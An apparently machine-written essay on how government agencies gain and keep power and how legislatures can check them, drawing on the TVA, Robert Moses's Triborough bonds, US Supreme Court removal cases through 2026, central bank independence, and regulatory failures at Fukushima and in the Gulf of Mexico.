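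An agency that depends on its reputation will care most about mistakes people can see. A drug that injures children makes the news, while patients who die waiting for a good drug usually don't know that a faster decision would have saved them. So the FDA has a reason to decide more slowly than is best for the public, even if every reviewer is honest and competent.

An agency's reputation can also exceed its performance. The forestry bureau mailed more than nine million circulars a year, and its opponents complained of a "publicity machine". Carpenter responds that strong reputations rested on real ability. His comparison with the Interior Department supports him, though three departments in one period cannot establish a general rule. The political scientist Samuel Kernell gave party politicians more of the credit for postal reform, and Carpenter published a reply in 2001. Their disagreement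 is hard to settle because an agency may get what it wants only because Congress already wants the same thing.

The most useful evidence is a public dispute in which senior politicians opposed the agency and lost. Researchers can see who defended the agency and whether those people could judge its work. Such support does not make the agency right. Moral reformers, for example, helped Anthony Comstock of the Post Office become the most feared censor in the United States.

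### Allies

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) got its support in a different way. Congress created it in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and produce fertiliser in a poor region of the South. Private power companies wanted to destroy it, and many local leaders distrusted anything run from Washington. Its directors promised to work through local institutions, which they called the "grass roots" approach. One director, David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, praised it as a new form of democracy.

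The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency on site in the early 1940s and was less impressed. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he described what he called cooptation, in which an organisation protects itself by bringing possible opponents into its own decision-making. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their network of county advisers. The colleges and advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. In return, the TVA gained powerful allies who defended it in Congress and left it free to generate electricity.

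The TVA's allies changed its policy. The agency had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them in public hands. Its agricultural staff, who shared the colleges' outlook, opposed public ownership, and the agency cut back its purchases. The staff also worked against other federal agencies that the Farm Bureau disliked, including one that lent money to poor tenant farmers. Black agricultural colleges had almost no part in the programme.

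Selznick distinguished between sharing real power and sharing only the appearance of it. The colleges could have hurt the TVA, so they got a real say. Ordinary farmers got local associations and committees, which helped to run the programme and made it look participatory but had little influence over policy. An organisation chart would probably have shown the committees but not the bargain with the colleges.

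SUNY Press' *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years, treats conflicts within the New Deal and "ruthless domination" as central to shaping the agency. If so, Selznick's picture of an agency adapting to its surroundings may be too simple. His broader point has some statistical support. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found that outside partners can lead a public body to favour its more advantaged clients.

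Wiley's coalition and the TVA's both protected their agencies, but Wiley had about a hundred supporters and could disappoint one of them, while the TVA could not easily disappoint the colleges. An investigator can judge an agency's allies by listing the outside groups with a say in its decisions, then looking for policies the agency dropped after those groups became involved and for the people who were worse off as a result.

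### Tolls, bonds and contracts

In the early 1930s, an American public authority was usually temporary. It sold bonds to build one bridge or tunnel, charged tolls until it had repaid the investors, then gave the structure to the city and closed. Robert Moses, who became New York City's parks commissioner in 1934 and ran several authorities at once, used the Triborough Bridge Authority to escape this pattern. The standard account is by the journalist Robert Caro. *The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974) covers Moses's whole career, and Caro's *New Yorker* articles from the same year explain the legal mechanisms.

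The tolls came in much faster than planned. The bonds for the lower level of the Henry Hudson Bridge cost about $156,000 a year in interest and repayments, which 1.56 million cars could cover at ten cents each. More than 10.3 million cars crossed in 1938. By then, Moses's authorities were on course to take in $4.5 million a year, enough to support about $81 million of forty-year bonds, while his bridge authorities owed only $46 million. Every new toll bridge would bring in more tolls to borrow against.

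The law was an obstacle for Moses because an authority could use a surplus only to repay its bonds early. The Henry Hudson Bridge would have paid for itself in about ten years, and he would then have lost control of it.

In 1937 Moses drafted amendments to the Triborough Act. The Act still began with the rule that the authority would exist only until it had paid its bonds in full. Many pages later, a new sentence allowed it to replace old bonds with new ones and to borrow for "any other corporate purpose". Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for the city, explained to Caro that Triborough could sell forty-year bonds, call them in after thirty-nine years and sell another forty years' worth, so it would never have to close. The same sentence weakened the legal limit on its debt, which was $53 million. If Triborough paid off $20 million out of tolls, it could borrow $20 million again and spend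 the money on roads "connecting" with the approaches to its bridges, which could mean nearly any road in the city.

A legislature can normally repeal a power it regrets granting, but Moses made that very difficult. The Act let Triborough write its powers over tolls, its own rules and anything else affecting the bonds' security into the resolutions under which it sold the bonds, and made those resolutions part of the contract with the buyers. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so once investors had bought the bonds, the legislature could not simply take those powers back.

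Mayor Fiorello LaGuardia discovered this in 1938, during a quarrel over hiring at Triborough. Moses threatened to take the matter to the bondholders' lawyers. LaGuardia replied that bondholders had no say in how the city ran its affairs, and Moses wrote back, "I think you had better read the agreements and contracts." LaGuardia read them with his legal advisers and dropped the subject. He could not dismiss Moses from Triborough either, because the law required specific charges of wrongdoing and he had none.

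Triborough's money also won Moses political support. Caro calculated that the authority paid out about $1 million a year in legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations retainers, and wrote that Moses steered these payments to politicians who then fought for him. Moses called the patronage charges baseless in a statement of August 1974, transcribed in *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* (Boeing, 2021), and pointed out that the Board of Estimate, which included the mayor, had consented to his city projects.

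Caro goes slightly too far when he writes that elected officials could never take the powers back. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may impair its own bond contract if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. But the exception is narrow. New York and New Jersey had repealed a 1962 promise to bondholders of the Port Authority, which ran other crossings, as part of an effort to move drivers onto public transport. The states lost because the Court found the repeal neither necessary nor reasonable.

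In 1966 a new mayor, John Lindsay, tried and failed to merge Triborough with the city's subway and bus agency so that toll surpluses could support public transport. The essayist Zack Friedman quotes Caro's remark that none of Lindsay's lawyers seemed to have heard of bond covenants, the promises that authorities make to their lenders. Governor Nelson Rockefeller then proposed a larger merger at state level, and Moses agreed to it in March 1967. The bondholders still had to accept it, and they did so in February 1968. Their trustee was the Chase Manhattan Bank, whose president was the governor's brother David.

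The Metropolitan Transportation Authority took over Triborough the following month. Moses lost the chairmanship and became a consultant. Triborough has since contributed more than $10 billion to public transport. The contracts had protected Moses only as long as his interests matched those of the bondholders, who wanted repayment and could get it under another chairman.

Many historians think Caro exaggerated Moses's power and the harm he did. Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson (2007), in *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, stress that he depended on federal money, followed federal priorities and often trimmed projects to satisfy objectors. In 1939 the War Department refused to let him build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan. Jackson argues that New York could not have recovered after the 1970s without Moses's roads, parks and housing, and that the car was becoming dominant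 everywhere; Los Angeles, for example, built nine hundred miles of highways. Even Caro admits that the city's other governments, before and after Moses, failed to build what its people needed. These are good reasons to doubt that Moses ruined New York, but they do much less to rebut Caro's account of the bonds.

A critic of such an agency should therefore read its bonds and long-term contracts as well as its statute, to find out who has to consent to a change, when the obligations end, and whether the agency can postpone that date by itself. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, New York still forbids certain competing crossings of the East River until Triborough has paid its bondholders. Triborough is one of many authorities in New York. Randolph, in *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool*, counted about 640 in 2007.

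### Being the only one who can do the job

LaGuardia could legally have dismissed Moses as parks commissioner, which would also have removed him from some of the smaller authorities. He did not dare, because the city had no engineers able to plan public works on Moses's scale and no money to hire them. Moses used toll revenue to keep a permanent staff of designers, so when federal money became available or the public demanded a new road, he already had complete drawings and cost estimates. A mayor who wanted a different route, or a railway instead, had to start from nothing and risk losing the grant.

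After the Second World War Moses also became the city's main source of information about what Washington would pay for. In 1946 he drafted the law creating his new post of City Construction Coordinator. One phrase in the law let him represent the city in dealings with state and federal agencies, and he used it to become the only person they dealt with. For about twenty years he told mayors that the federal Bureau of Public Roads would never accept a tunnel for a planned expressway across Lower Manhattan. In 1965 Mayor Robert Wagner went to Washington and learned that this was untrue. The Atomic Energy Commission had a stronger monopoly of information because breaking it was a crime.

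Unlike the slaves in Weber's example, Moses could resign, and he often threatened to. Mayors gave in because they needed the next bridge before the next election. In 1962 he tried the same threat on Governor Rockefeller, who accepted his resignation from his state posts, and the state parks stayed open. Moses had been hard to replace, but the mayors, who had never paid anyone to find out how hard, had probably overestimated the difficulty.

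An easy test, then, is to ask the overseer for a plan to run the system without the agency's present leaders. The plan should include a cost and a date, and be written by people the agency does not employ. If no such plan exists, nobody knows whether the agency is indispensable, and its leaders can keep claiming that it is.

### Which kinds of power can be corrected

Each source of power leaves different evidence and needs a different counterweight.

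| Source | Sign | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Politicians attack the agency and then give way | Open records and outsiders able to test its results |
| Allies | The agency drops policies that its partners dislike | Disclosure of the partners' role and a real say for those who lose |
| Revenue and contracts | Lenders or contractors must consent to reform | Contracts limited to repayment, with an end date the agency cannot move |
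| Indispensability | The overseer has no costed alternative | A second team of specialists with access to the agency's data |

Power built on reputation can serve the public because the agency has to keep earning that reputation. In 1902 Congress gave the Interior Department more than $100 million to irrigate dry land in the West and wide freedom to choose the projects. The department squandered the money, and about a decade later Congress put every project under outside review. This kind of correction depends on people seeing the failure. Triborough kept its good name for decades partly because courts treated its records like those of a private company, so reporters had no right to read them.

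A contract stays in force however badly the agency performs, and a monopoly may grow stronger with time as rival specialists find other work. Moses's reputation suffered in the 1950s as his highways and slum clearance forced huge numbers of people from their homes. If he had depended on reputation alone, he would probably have lost power then, but he kept Triborough until 1968.

Lenders need some protection, since few would finance a bridge if the next legislature could abolish its tolls. But a promise to keep charging tolls until the authority had repaid its lenders would have covered most of that risk. The lenders did not need a clause that let Triborough hire its own lawyers against the mayor.

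## Deciding who appoints, removes and pays the experts

Mayor LaGuardia could not dismiss Robert Moses from Triborough because the law required specific charges of wrongdoing. Lawyers call this kind of rule for-cause protection. An official who has it keeps the job until the term ends, unless whoever holds the removal power can show a stated fault such as neglect of duty. Officials without it serve at will, meaning their superior can dismiss them for any reason or none. The rule protected Moses from an elected mayor, but it can also protect an honest engineer from a minister who dislikes her findings. Until June 2026, Congress could grant this protection to the members of most American regulatory commissions. The Supreme Court has now ended that for nearly all of them, which leaves anyone designing an American agency with weaker safeguards.

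### Heads, terms and parties

An agency with a single head is easier to hold responsible for mistakes. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", since each can blame the others. But a commissioner who disagrees with the majority still has an office, a salary and access to the files. In 1956 Thomas Murray, a dissenting member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a congressional committee about the safety doubts over the Lake Erie reactor. If the chairman, Lewis Strauss, had run the agency alone, Congress might not have heard about them before construction began.

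Fixed terms are meant to stop a new president from replacing everyone at once, and staggering them spreads out the vacancies. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years. If every governor stayed to the end, a president would fill two seats in four years and would need a second term to choose a majority. At the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five seats and five-year terms, a president could choose a majority within three years. Many officials leave early, so presidents usually fill more seats than this. Renewable terms also give officials who want another term a reason to please whoever grants it. The governor of the Bank of England can serve only one term, which lasts eight years.

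Some commissions also limit how many members can come from one party. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party. Minority members can read internal papers and publish dissents, and they have a political motive to expose the majority's mistakes. But the limit only covers party membership, so a president can look for a compliant member of the other party.

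Senate confirmation gives legislators a say over who is appointed. It gives them little control over an official who has taken office, and a president can avoid it for a time by leaving seats empty.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican who had called the FTC an instrument of oppression, without alleging any of those faults. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay.

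Roosevelt had good reason to expect a win, because in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had upheld the dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent and described the president's removal power in sweeping terms. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices ruled unanimously against him. They reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power, because it helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of laws, and helped the courts by hearing cases. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same pattern, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

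The Court gradually abandoned that reasoning. It conceded in 1988 that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935, and in *Seila Law* (2020) it refused to let Congress protect an agency's sole director from being fired without cause. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

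Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. He needs subordinates to do that work, and he can answer for their conduct only if he can remove them. Roberts counts the FTC's commissioners among these subordinates because the agency executes the law when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for large penalties. If the commissioners govern badly, voters then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts adds that agencies protected from presidential removal remained subject to politics and became more dependent on Congress.

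Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that stability and impartiality are also constitutional values, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them against responsiveness. She also argued that the FTC had already been accountable. The president chose its chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties, and the agency's priorities had changed visibly with each administration. Without removal protection, she wrote, the other safeguards are much weaker. A president can get around a party limit by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. The FTC was down to two members when the Court ruled.

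Roberts is right that an elected official should be answerable for a failing regulator. But a bad decision at the FTC has only a very indirect effect on a presidential election. Voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and a president in his second term will not face them again. A president may also want the wrong thing from an agency, as Nixon did when he pressed for faster reactor licensing while safety questions were still unresolved.

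Dismissal at will also fits Bovens's definition of accountability poorly, because a president who can fire a commissioner for any reason need not listen to an explanation first. For-cause protection requires the president to state a charge, but it prevents him from removing a diligent and honest official for making the wrong decisions.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress gave these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes partly because presidents did not fully control them, and now presidents do. If the president vetoed a bill to take a power back, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what it had given away by a simple majority.

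### The Federal Reserve exception and the open questions

On the same day, Roberts wrote another opinion with the opposite result. In August 2025 a housing official had accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of claiming two homes at once as her principal residence on mortgage papers in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, Trump posted that she must resign. Five days later he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

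The Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave Cook in office while the litigation continues. The immediate reason was procedural. Her fixed term and for-cause protection entitled her to an account of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post provided none of these. Roberts also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on a governor's work. Without that threshold, any misstep could serve as a pretext for removing a governor whose votes on interest rates the president dislikes.

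He found the protection constitutional because the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, had also been largely free of presidential control. That history is accurate but is a narrow basis for an exception. According to a footnote, the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy, so Congress could not reliably protect a technology regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

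The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left Trump free to try again. He opened a new inquiry in October, a few weeks after the central bank raised interest rates against his wishes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the White House has set a hearing for 14 December and that Cook will not attend unless the process changes. The right to a hearing gives an official less protection when the person who wants to remove them also chooses the panel.

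*Slaughter* left several other protections undecided:

- **Inferior officers.** These are officials with a superior below the president, such as the head of a division. An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect some of them, but Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects new challenges.
- **Career civil servants.** Most of an agency's engineers and inspectors are in this group. The law professor Gillian Metzger, quoted in the ABA Journal, called the majority's wording "extraordinarily broad" and noted that it made no exception for them.
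- **Specialised courts and tribunals.** The majority expressly put aside the Tax Court and similar bodies. The dissenters asked what would happen to boards that mostly judge disputes but also do other work.
- **Bodies that only investigate and report.** The majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, if they exercise no executive power.

For someone designing an expert agency, the most useful model is a body that investigates and reports but does not make the decisions. Congress already has one in the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, whose head serves a fifteen-year term and whom the president cannot dismiss. A similar body could inspect reactors or laboratories and publish its findings, but it could not grant or revoke licences. The president would control licensing decisions, but not all the information about them.

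### Does independence work?

The best argument for independence comes from monetary policy. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977. A government gains by promising low inflation and then breaking its promise. Workers who expect stable prices accept modest wages. If prices then rise, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and the government looks successful.

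Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 points to the government, and the harm done by inflation equals the square of the rate. The government's results are then:

| Inflation people expect | Inflation they get | Gain from surprise | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 2% | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 2% | 0% | −8 | 0 | −8 |

If people believe the promise of zero inflation, the government does best by breaking it, for a net gain of 4. But people anticipate this, so they expect 2 per cent inflation and demand wages to match. The government's least bad choice is then to deliver 2 per cent, which leaves the country with inflation and no extra jobs. A central banker who ignores the gain from surprise inflation would deliver zero inflation. If people trust her to stay in office, they expect zero inflation too, and the result improves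 from −4 to 0. Protection from dismissal helps here because it makes the promise believable.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested the idea in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), using data from sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and averaged about 3 per cent inflation. Italy, New Zealand and Spain had the least independent ones and averaged between 7 and 8.5 per cent. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

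The 1993 comparison of sixteen countries cannot establish that central bank independence caused low inflation. Germans, for example, remembered hyperinflation and might have elected governments that kept prices stable even without an independent central bank. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a financial industry opposed to inflation could produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron studied about sixty countries in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997) and found that independence mattered little once they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade. But Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) and still found an effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Independence probably lowers inflation, but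 by less than the 1993 comparison suggests.

There is less evidence about other kinds of agency. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty studied national competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels. They measured quality by the authorities' ratings in a trade journal, Global Competition Review. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians got better ratings. Formal duties to account to politicians had no clear effect.

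This is mildly encouraging, since it gives no sign that answering to politicians harms an agency's work. But the ratings draw on the opinions of lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities, so they may partly measure professional approval. A statutory duty may also be a poor guide to how hard anyone questions the officials.

It is also unclear how far the central bank argument extends to dangerous technologies. Reactor safety has a similar timing problem, because a government gets the electricity now and its successors run the risk of an accident. But everyone can judge an independent central bank by the inflation rate, which statistical offices publish every month, while nobody can publish the true chance of a meltdown. If legislators protect a safety regulator from dismissal, they need some other way to find out whether it is doing its job well.

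Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned considerations like these into a set of conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would give a policy to an independent agency only if legislators can state the goal clearly, the public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and politicians would have trouble keeping their own promises. The agency's tools should be likely to work, and outside experts should be able to judge how it uses them. Legislators must be able to oversee it, and society should be able to reward the agency's leaders with prestige for doing the job well. The agency should not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

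The Atomic Energy Commission would have failed several of these conditions, because its goals conflicted and secrecy left few qualified outsiders. The condition on values is hard for any safety agency to meet because, as Dahl pointed out, science cannot settle how much risk to accept. Legislators could set the acceptable risk and let the agency work out whether a particular reactor meets it. Even central banks do not fully meet these conditions, since a change in interest rates helps savers at the expense of borrowers or the reverse.

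### Who sets the budget

Who decides how much an agency can spend matters more than where the money comes from. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the firms it licenses, but Congress sets the total each year. Reactor owners therefore pay for their regulator but cannot directly cut its budget, though they can lobby the legislators who vote on it.

Annual appropriation is a legislature's strongest means of controlling an agency, even when the agency's leaders are protected from removal. In the late 1970s the FTC, whose commissioners could be removed only for cause, proposed restricting television advertising aimed at children. Broadcasters and food companies objected, and in 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, briefly closing it, and passed a law curbing its powers. The episode supports Roberts's claim that such agencies were never free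 of politics. It also shows a risk of annual budgets, which let regulated firms try every year to punish an agency through friendly legislators.

Fees give an agency steadier money, but they can come with conditions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their applications, and industry fees now supply nearly half of its budget. In return, the agency promised to meet review deadlines, and it renegotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The problem seems to be the deadline rather than the fee, since reviewers would face the same deadline pressure if taxpayers funded the reviews.

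Fees are most dangerous when firms can choose their regulator. American savings banks paid the Office of Thrift Supervision to supervise them, and could switch to another agency by changing their type of charter. A Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), found that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Between 2004 and 2008, examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there, but their superiors took little action until shortly before the bank failed in September 2008. It was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later. A single compulsory regulator would have removed the threat of a bank leaving, but it would still have depended on one large payer, which could be a serious problem in an industry with only a handful of firms.

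A self-funded agency needs neither a yearly budget vote nor fees set by others. The Federal Reserve gets most of its income from interest on securities it owns, and it sets its own budget. Congress gave a share of this money to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created after the 2008 financial crisis. Each year the bureau's director could draw whatever was "reasonably necessary", up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law.

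In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. Congress does not have to vote on the money every year. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the bureau could now finance its own agenda without congressional control.

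The bureau lost its independence when the president changed. *Seila Law* had made its director removable at will, and in February 2025 Trump dismissed the director he had inherited. The acting director, Russell Vought, then told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the limit on its funding from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Self-funding had protected the bureau from legislators who wanted to deprive it of money, but it could not protect the bureau from a director who wanted the same thing. Self-funding is much less useful without for-cause protection, which Triborough had in addition to its toll revenue.

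### Pay and the next job

Regulators and the firms they supervise recruit the same people. The Congressional Budget Office (2017), in *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees, 2011 to 2015*, found that federal workers with a doctorate or professional degree earned 24 per cent less in wages than similar workers in private firms, and 18 per cent less when benefits were included. Federal workers with no more than a high school education earned considerably more than their private counterparts. Government pay is therefore least competitive for the specialists that expert agencies depend on.

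Many agency experts leave for industry. In a 2016 *BMJ* article, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 Food and Drug Administration reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies. This was a small group in one field, and taking an industry job is not evidence that a reviewer did the agency job badly.

An official who hopes to join industry might go easy on future employers, or might be tough to show how well she knows the rules. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both possibilities in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), following 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, though the researchers could not rule out favours in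 some subgroups. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and were also lenient towards other likely employers.

The difference may come from how visible the work is. Trial lawyers win or lose in public, so law firms can see how good they are. Patent examiners make many small decisions that few people check, so leniency is hard to detect and a reputation for toughness brings them little benefit. Much licensing and safety inspection looks more like patent examination, which is a reason to have a second official review decisions and to record who approved what.

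Waiting periods help too. American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave. A longer ban would offer more protection, but it would make the job less attractive to people who already accept lower pay. Several financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve, can pay more than the ordinary federal scale. An agency that wants its specialists to accept a two-year ban will probably need the same freedom.

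## Separating the promotion of a technology from its safety

An official may favour an industry without any hope of working for it, because helping the industry grow is part of her job. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the agency had to promote reactors as well as keep them safe. Official inquiries into disasters in Japan and the Gulf of Mexico blamed similar arrangements. But critics have complained for decades that the regulator Congress created in the break-up has no reason to approve anything, because its only duty is safety.

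### How a dual mandate biases an agency

An agency can count the reactors it licensed last year but not the accidents it prevented. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, rewarding that one draws effort away from the other. The law professor Eric Biber similarly argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that government agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure or that interfere with their main work.

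Safety findings often delay projects that others in the agency have promised to a minister, and the person who decides whether to act on a finding may be the one who made the promise. Companies also put more pressure on the agency than the public does. A company can gain or lose hundreds of millions of dollars from one licence, so it hires lawyers and follows every meeting. Millions of people may bear the risk, but each faces only a slightly higher chance of harm, and most never hear about the decision.

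Suppose a reactor is worth $5 billion to the country and a bad accident would cost $500 billion. The reactor is worth approving on expected cost alone if the lifetime chance of an accident is below 1 in 100. Suppose also that the agency gets full credit for the electricity but expects only a tenth of the blame for an accident, because any accident will probably happen under later officials. That agency would accept a risk of up to 1 in 10. An agency that gets all the blame and no credit would accept no risk at all. The public might reasonably want a stricter standard than expected cost, as Dahl argued, but neither agency would apply that standard either.

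### The Japanese regulator before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency's officials moved between safety posts and other jobs in the ministry.

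Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission reported that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions to act. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, and their managers asked for more study. According to a separate government inquiry, TEPCO gave the regulator that figure four days before the disaster.

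The commission also reported that a second safety body, which advised the cabinet, told the plant operators they did not need to plan for a long power failure. The safety body then asked the operators to write the justification for not doing so.

The commission called the accident "manmade" and described the relationship between regulators and operators as capture. In a passage quoted in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report*, it called the regulators' independence from politicians, the promoting ministries and the operators "a mockery". It also traced the capture to the regulators' lack of expertise. Moving them to another ministry would not fix that, because officials who cannot check an operator's calculations have to rely on the operator.

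The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 under the Ministry of the Environment. One stated purpose of its founding Act, as published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), is to solve the problems that arise when a single organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint the five members, and to dismiss one for misconduct or incapacity. The authority must also report to the Diet every year.

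Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has been willing to obstruct the government's plans. In January 2026, when Japan was trying to restart reactors faster, the authority scrapped its review of two reactors at the Hamaoka plant because the owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified earthquake data. At the time, 13 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors were running, according to Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026).

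Chubu told the authority that it had generated twenty simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had picked the one they wanted, then chosen nineteen others that made it look average. Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The company's president and chairman announced their resignations in September, and Chubu withdrew its application.

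The authority learned of Chubu's fraud from a whistleblower in February 2025, after approving the company's earthquake estimate in September 2023, according to The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has passed them. Chubu passed such a task by manipulating its data. Separating promotion from safety probably made the authority more willing to act on bad news, but it still relied on someone else to report the fraud.

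### Oil revenue and drilling safety

The US Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and policed safety on the rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico over the next three months.

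The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes the commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, as saying the conflict had led to "revenue trumping safety". He also said the companies had "consistently outmatched" their regulators. The rig's crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them of the blowout, and the agency had no rules requiring the test or specifying how to do it. A 2010 Interior Department review found 55 inspectors for about 3,000 installations in the Gulf.

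The agency already had a bad reputation. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy firms, steered contracts to favourites, and had sex and used drugs with industry staff. That scandal centred on a Colorado office that sold the government's oil, so it is weaker evidence about rig inspections than people often assume. The missing rule and the shortage of inspectors are better evidence of neglect, though either could have resulted from a tight budget or from the desire for revenue.

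The Interior Department first reorganised the agency under a new name. The commission's co-chairmen objected that all its divisions still answered to the same senior official. In 2011 the department finished splitting the agency into a bureau for leasing, a bureau for safety and an office for revenue. The commission had wanted further changes, including a safety chief with a fixed term.

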